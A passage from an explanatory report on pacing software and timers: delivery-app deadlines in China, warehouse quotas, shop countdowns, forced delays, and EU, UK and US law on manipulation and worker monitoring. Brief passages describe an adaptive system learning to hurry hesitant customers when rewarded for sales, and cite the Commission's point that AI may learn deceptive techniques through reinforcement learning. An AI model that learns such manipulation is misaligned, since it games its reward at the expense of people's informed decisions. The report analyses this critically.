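A year later, Meituan explained part of how it sets delivery times. Caixin Global's *Meituan offers glimpse into how takeout delivery times are set* (2021) describes allowances for distance, a city's geography and traffic, and each step of a delivery, including the restaurant's cooking time. Meituan also said it was working on adding time for abnormal conditions. *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China* cites a search that found 690 court rulings connected with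 riders' traffic accidents between 2020 and 2023.

The fines for lateness took longer to end. *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人* (赵, 2026) traces the change from a 2022 trial with Meituan's regular riders, through a 2024 trial with freelancers in Quanzhou, to a points system that now covers the whole country. In November 2026, China's national trade union federation announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale (formerly Ele.me) had ended all deductions for lateness.

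Delivery riders now lose points instead of money when they are late. If they lose too many, they have to take training or stop receiving orders for a time, so a late delivery can still cost them income. But the loss is no longer immediate, and one rider told 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026) that he no longer panicked at red lights. Another felt calmer but still wanted five to ten more minutes per delivery.

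In some of the trial cities, the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% after the fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. This suggests that the fines had done little to prevent late orders. Accident figures from the same cities would be a better test of whether riders became safer.

Platforms also changed delivery deadlines in 2026. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) cites a rider in Tianjin who said that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. Platforms allow for red lights in two ways, which create different incentives. Meituan automatically adds time based on the average stop at each junction (云飞, *美团推进算法治理优化*, 2026), so a rider who runs the light may keep the extra time. In Suzhou, the app records how long a rider actually waits and adds that time back, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Running the light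 there gives the rider no extra time before the deadline, but it still frees time for another order.

#### Warehouses

Warehouse workers face a similar conflict between pace and safety. *The Injury-Productivity Trap* (2024), a US Senate committee's staff report, found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that had linked working speed to injuries. Amazon rejected the report and said that the internal study's analysis was invalid. The comparison with other warehouses does not isolate the effect of pace, since the kind of work and the reporting of injuries can also differ, and it does not show that software kept raising the targets. Still, pace is a plausible enough cause of injuries that an operator should investigate it.

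#### How to notice tightening

Xu and Zhang's agent measured every saving against a fixed starting time, so its standard did not tighten while it ran. But they took its target from the fastest-improving group in their earlier experiment. If developers did the same with each new version, the best result so far would become the minimum for the next version each time.

An operator can detect this by comparing today's limit with the original one and with the time a careful person needs while following every rule. The careful person's time should come from observed trials, because ordinary work records may include people who broke rules to save time. It can then be the minimum limit the software may set. Rising injuries, rule violations or resignations after a cut to the limit are reasons to reverse it, even if nearly everyone still finishes on time.

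### The same tool with a new goal

A pacing tool can also cause harm when its operator starts using it for another purpose. Meituan's photo check was meant to improve safety, but it gave riders another deadline, with fines of 300 to 1,000 yuan for failing the check. A similar check at Ele.me originally allowed 15 minutes, but riders told *Renwu* that the company had cut this to five.

Customers can similarly come to treat an estimate as a promise. Meituan showed customers an earlier arrival time than the one it gave riders. In one screenshot, the customer's app showed 19:12, while the rider's limit was 19:45. When a rider complained, customer service told him to explain to customers that the earlier time was only an estimate. Riders believed its real purpose was to please customers, and they had to deal with customers' anger when that time passed. By 2026, platforms had begun showing customers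 a range of arrival times instead.

Some online shops use countdown timers to sell things. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found 393 countdown timers on 361 of them. About 40% of the timers (157, on 140 sites) were false, meaning that the timer restarted or the offer remained available after time ran out. Only about 1% of all the sites searched had a false timer.

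This is good evidence that false timers existed and were easy to detect, but it doesn't show how many people bought something they later regretted. The timers also weren't necessarily adaptive, since a shop can restart a countdown without machine learning.

Adaptive software could make it harder to spot when a company hurries hesitant customers. A financial website might use a program that gives these customers more time so they can choose a suitable product. Suppose the company then rewards the program for completed sales instead of suitable choices. If hesitant customers tend to leave when they have time to think, the program will learn to hurry them. It can still use the same timer and the same data about hesitation, so customers may not notice the change.

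The clearest warning sign is a change in the reward or in the figures managers use to judge the tool. A company that introduced a timer to reduce mistakes, but now reports only sales or cases per hour, has probably changed its goal even if the stated purpose is the same. Refunds and cancellations soon after a countdown are another sign. Anyone can repeat Mathur and colleagues' test by letting the timer reach zero and checking whether the offer ends.

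### When waiting does the damage

Forced delays are easier to defend than pressure to hurry, but they still take people's time. A worker who handles 300 cases a day and must wait ten seconds on each spends 50 minutes a day waiting. If the delay prevents one mistake per 100 cases, that is nearly 17 minutes of waiting for each mistake prevented.

A badly timed pause can itself be dangerous. Meituan once made riders stop at random moments to watch safety videos and blocked new orders until the video ended. A rider in Hunan had pulled over to watch one during a busy period when a speeding bicycle hit him. He sprained his ankle and had to take time off work. This is a single anecdote, but the design has an obvious flaw. Unless the app also stops the delivery clock, a two-minute pause leaves a rider 28 minutes to make a 30-minute delivery, which can make him hurry when the pause was meant to make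 him careful.

Medicine provides stronger evidence. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work with or without a prescribing alert. The alert nearly blocked them from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make warfarin's effects dangerously strong. Clinicians who saw the alert refrained from reordering the drug 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group.

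The alert greatly reduced risky choices, as its designers wanted, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The alert was a fixed rule rather than an adaptive system, and a near-block is a stronger measure than a ten-second wait. Still, the trial shows that a large fall in risky choices does not prove a delay safe, because the same obstacle that prevents one patient's bleeding can leave another's infection untreated.

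An adaptive system could delay emergency care if it imposed longer waits on difficult or unusual cases, since emergencies are often both. It could also misclassify a doctor's quick response as careless when the doctor is hurrying because the patient is getting worse.

Operators should record how long people wait after they first try to act, and examine the longest waits as well as the average. Frequent overrides, or workarounds such as phoning a colleague whose screen isn't locked, suggest that the delay is appearing in the wrong places. Where a few seconds can matter, people need a way to skip the wait immediately and explain why afterward.

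Some delays protect people because they are hard to skip. Meituan reminds riders to rest after eight hours of handling orders and logs them off after twelve. A rider who is exhausted but needs the money might dismiss every reminder, so an easy override would defeat the purpose of the cutoff. The cutoff still costs that rider income, and it may just send them to a competitor's app. To find out whether the forced rest works, Meituan would have to compare accidents late in the shift, and riders' total hours across platforms.

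## What do existing laws say about software that sets people's pace?

Few laws deal directly with pace. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative software and will regulate many systems that manage workers, while narrower rules cover delivery apps, warehouses, shop timers, online gambling and web pages. Most of these rules apply only when there is a lie, a penalty or serious harm, so they usually don't cover an honest cue that only makes people hurry.

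### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers an AI system only if all four of these conditions hold:

- the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
- the technique materially distorts people's behavior, or aims to;
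- it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- the decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission reads them, but the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

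The guidelines describe a subliminal technique as one that influences people without their awareness of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions. One listed example is "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters users' perception of time, making them impatient and dependent. The entry is one sentence long and names no product. A clock that secretly runs fast fits it easily, but a visible bar fits less well because it mainly changes how urgent a question feels. The Commission also warns that nothing on its list is illegal unless the other conditions are met too.

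A visible bar might count instead as a purposefully manipulative technique, since that category includes influence that people notice but cannot resist. The students who raced a bar they knew was harmless come close to fitting that description. The manipulation does not have to be intended. The European Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning because they improve its performance. An operator whose agent learned to hurry people this way could not escape the ban just by showing that no human had chosen the timing.

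The next two conditions require a substantial effect on behavior and on the ability to decide. To make an informed decision under the guidelines, people must know their options, the risks of each and how the system might affect their behavior. Authorities will usually consider the average person in the affected group, but they may examine particular individuals when a system tailors its influence. A 5% speedup on sums is hard to call substantial, but the average could be misleading if a timer changes only a few important decisions.

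Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects build up. Short, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often, so a few minutes of anxiety over practice sums would not qualify. Harm to people other than the user also counts, so the same bar on a radiologist's screen could meet this condition if it made missed tumors reasonably likely. Authorities would then ask whether the operator could have foreseen the harm and had taken precautions. An operator who rewarded the software only for speed and never measured errors would have a weak defense.

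The table applies the four conditions to three examples.

| Condition | Harmless bar above practice sums | Clock that an AI system secretly speeds up while people choose investments | Announced ten-second wait before a bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Material change in behavior | Probably not | Depends on how wrong the clock is | It delays the transfer but leaves the choice open |
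| Impaired decision | Probably not | Yes, if people lose enough time to choose differently | No |
| Significant harm | No | Yes, if large losses are likely | Unlikely, unless the transfer is urgent |
| Illegal under Article 5(1)(a)? | No | Only if it meets every condition | No |

So even a falsified clock can be legal under this article, although it is the clearest case of manipulation on most philosophical definitions. The ban would not cover a clock that made office workers a few percent faster and caused no serious harm. It also would not cover an ordinary program that runs a clock at a fixed false rate, because that is not an AI system. The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research.

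A hidden technique can fall outside the ban if people consent to it. The European Commission gives the example of a language course that tells learners it uses subliminal techniques, which they freely agree to. By the same reasoning, someone could ask an app for a fast clock, much as people set their watches five minutes ahead. The Commission also gives the example of security training that tricks staff with simulated phishing messages. A trainer could presumably add a false countdown to teach people to resist real ones.

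A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. It requires significant harm, as the first ban does, but not a hidden technique, so it could apply to an openly displayed countdown that pushes people in serious debt into ruinous loans. Tiredness is not a listed vulnerability. A lending app that waited for signs of fatigue before making its offer would more likely fall under the first ban, because the guidelines include exploiting "situational factors" among manipulative techniques.

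### Inferring stress from biometric signals

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban does not require proof of harm. The European Commission reads it as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice, heartbeat and the way someone types.

This creates a problem for the office timer Xu and Zhang proposed, which would appear when someone was absent-minded and disappear when they were anxious. In the EU, an employer could not use a webcam or heart monitor to detect either state for this purpose. The guidelines rule out measuring employees' anxiety or boredom, and inferring students' interest and attention. The ban applies even if the employer wants to reduce the pressure on workers, and the article has no exception for workers who consent.

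Xu and Zhang's actual agent is a different case because it used only response times and did not infer how anyone felt. A worker could also press a button to report that the bar was stressing her, since that involves no biometric inference.

The exceptions are narrow. Medical use means treatment with approved medical devices or help for people with particular needs, such as employees with autism. It does not include monitoring stress across an office or looking for burnout. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so an employer might be allowed to monitor stress or poor concentration in people who handle dangerous chemicals, but could not use the data to judge their performance.

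The Act does not cover fatigue, because it classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a system may tell a tired driver to rest. Legality depends on what the software infers from the signal. The same sensor could be legal for detecting fatigue and illegal for detecting frustration.

The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education. Under the guidelines, an adult may use an emotion-reading language app at home, but a school may not require students to use one. Since 2 August 2026, operators of legal emotion-recognition systems have had to tell people about them.

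### Which duties to workers apply now?

The AI Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which companies may use if they meet detailed requirements. This category includes workplace systems that allocate tasks according to people's behavior or that monitor and evaluate their performance. According to the Act's explanatory *Recital 57*, they are included because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

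These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

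| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for high-risk systems that manage workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed duties include Article 26(7), which will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. It will not require workers' consent.

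Not every pacing tool at work will be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address where to draw the line. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, routine tools with little impact can fall outside the high-risk category, but tools that materially affect workers' rights or prospects cannot. A pacing tool that sends everyone's speed to a manager for performance reviews would almost certainly be high-risk, while one that deletes the times after each session and shows them to nobody might not be.

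Under the European Union's amended rules, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly. The supplier can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear how the design-change test applies to a system that keeps learning. A supplier could argue that the design is unchanged even after the system has learned to put far more pressure on tired workers.

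Older health and safety law fills part of the gap. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to ease monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. The annex to a 1990 directive on computer screens requires systems to display information at a pace adapted to users, and forbids software that checks workers' output without their knowledge. Neither directive bans a pacing bar, but an employer who secretly timed answers to decide when to hurry people would probably break the 1990 one.

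### Delivery apps and warehouse quotas

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive forbids digital labor platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making in any way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health. Platforms must also assess the risk of accidents and psychological strain. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, this rule applies even without deception or significant harm.

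The directive does not define undue pressure, so courts and national authorities will have to decide what counts. There is a strong case for including a delivery time limit that riders can meet only by riding against traffic. The case is much weaker for an empty bar on a data-labeling site, unless workers have reason to think they will lose future tasks by ignoring it.

Article 12 protects only people who have an employment relationship with the platform, but the directive's rules on transparency and personal data also cover freelancers. Platforms must tell them about automated systems and the main factors behind decisions, and cannot process personal data about their emotional or psychological state. This ban goes further than the AI Act because it applies even when the data is not biometric.

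EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive normally cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, a rider would generally have to rely on existing national law in a dispute with a platform.

Several US states regulate the pace of warehouse work. California's law, in force since 2022, covers large employers and defines a quota as a speed or output standard that workers can be punished for missing. Employers must describe in writing each quota and the consequences of missing it. They cannot enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Workers can also request their own speed records for the previous 90 days. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

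Under California's definition, a pace target is not a quota if workers face no penalty for missing it. It would become part of a quota if a manager disciplined people who repeatedly missed it. Quota laws are harder to apply to software that keeps adjusting the target. New York, for example, requires employers to give workers an updated written description within two business days of a change, which is hard to do when a program changes the target every few minutes.

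In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas and appealed. The state argued that Amazon's practice of comparing workers with their peers was the kind of system the law was meant to stop. If that view prevails, a standard that moves with other workers' results can count as a quota, and an employer could not avoid the law by letting software set one.

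### Countdown timers in shops

EU consumer law bans the most common kind of false timer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision and deny people the time to make an informed choice. A countdown that restarts when it reaches zero, like many that Mathur and colleagues found, is a clear example. Authorities do not have to prove that anyone lost money.

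Britain kept the same ban after leaving the EU and moved it into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. Even before that, its investigation led the discount site Wowcher to promise in 2024 to stop using misleading countdowns.

An accurate countdown passes this test, even if a shop chose its timing to cut short a customer's thinking. For example, the shop's software might detect that she is hesitating and offer her a discount that really does end in ten minutes. EU law requires a shop to disclose that it has personalized a price through automated decision-making, but that rule does not cover how long the countdown lasts.

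The shop could still break the directive's rules against aggressive selling, which take account of timing and of pressure that significantly limits a person's freedom of choice. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that it was not automatically aggressive for a phone company to make customers sign contracts while a courier waited at the door. The practice could become aggressive if the courier added pressure, for example by warning that signing later would mean worse terms. The same reasoning might apply to a true countdown, although a clock on a web page is easier to ignore than a courier at the door.

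The law lets people reverse some hurried decisions. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases and most consumer loans within 14 days. This helps a borrower who signed under a five-minute countdown, but only if she notices the problem in time and can repay what she borrowed.

### Minimum game speeds and extra time

Online gambling in Britain is one of the few areas where the law imposes a delay. Since October 2021 the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, has required at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online slot machine spin and the start of the next. Since January 2025 most other online casino games have had to take at least five seconds. The regulator has also banned features that speed up the result.

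The slot rule allows at most 1,440 spins an hour, which still leaves little time to reflect on each one. The rule is easy to check because nobody has to prove that a player felt pressure or made a worse decision. But it sets only a minimum wait between spins, so a gambling site could obey it and still use software to vary the wait from, say, three to six seconds in whatever pattern kept people playing longest.

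Web accessibility rules work in the other direction, by giving people more time. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for websites, require most time limits to be adjustable. A site can meet the requirement in one of three ways:

- let people turn the limit off before they reach it;
- let them set it to at least ten times its normal length;
- warn them before time runs out, give them at least 20 seconds to ask for more with a simple action, and let them do so at least ten times.

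A person with a tremor could then have at least 50 seconds for a question that normally allowed five. The standard makes exceptions for real-time events such as auctions, for limits longer than 20 hours, and for activities that extra time would make pointless. A speed test might qualify for the last exception, but a form with an arbitrary limit would not.

Nothing happens when Xu and Zhang's bar fills, so it is not a time limit, but a separate part of the standard covers it. People usually need a way to pause, stop or hide anything on a page that moves or updates automatically beside other content. For movement, this applies only if it lasts more than five seconds, and the bar keeps moving until the student answers. A website that followed the standard would therefore probably need the "Hide bar" button proposed earlier, although this requirement is not about manipulation.

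The standard is legally binding only where legislation adopts it. EU rules apply these requirements to public bodies' websites and, since June 2025, to many commercial services, including online shops and consumer banking. Countries may exempt most of the content on schools' own websites, even though schools are among the places where a timer is most likely to be a problem. The time-limit rule also doesn't address forced delays, because it protects only people who need more time.

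### What about an honest bar?

If an operator uses an adaptive bar openly, doesn't penalize people for ignoring it and causes no serious harm, the operator's legal position depends almost entirely on where the bar appears.

| Setting | Forbidden | Must be disclosed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU office | Timing workers secretly; inferring stress from biometric data, with narrow exceptions | That the software measures output; fuller notice from December 2027 if the system is high-risk | How much openly applied pressure is acceptable |
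| EU work platform | Undue pressure on employed workers | The automated system and the main factors in its decisions | What counts as undue pressure |
| California warehouse | Nothing under the quota law | Nothing under the quota law, unless slow workers risk punishment | Pressure without punishment |
| EU or UK online shop | A false claim that an offer is about to end | Personalized prices, in the EU | True countdowns aimed at hesitant customers |
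| EU practice website for adults | No specific rule against the bar | What personal data it collects and why | Whether hurrying people is worthwhile |

The law restricts the practice website the least. Its main legal duty comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organizations to tell people why they collect their personal data. European regulators warned in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. "Improving performance" would probably be too vague too.

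That duty covers only the data, so the operator does not have to find out whether the pressure leads people to make more mistakes, or tell them that nobody has checked. If the program keeps no information that could identify anyone, even the duty to explain its purpose may not apply.
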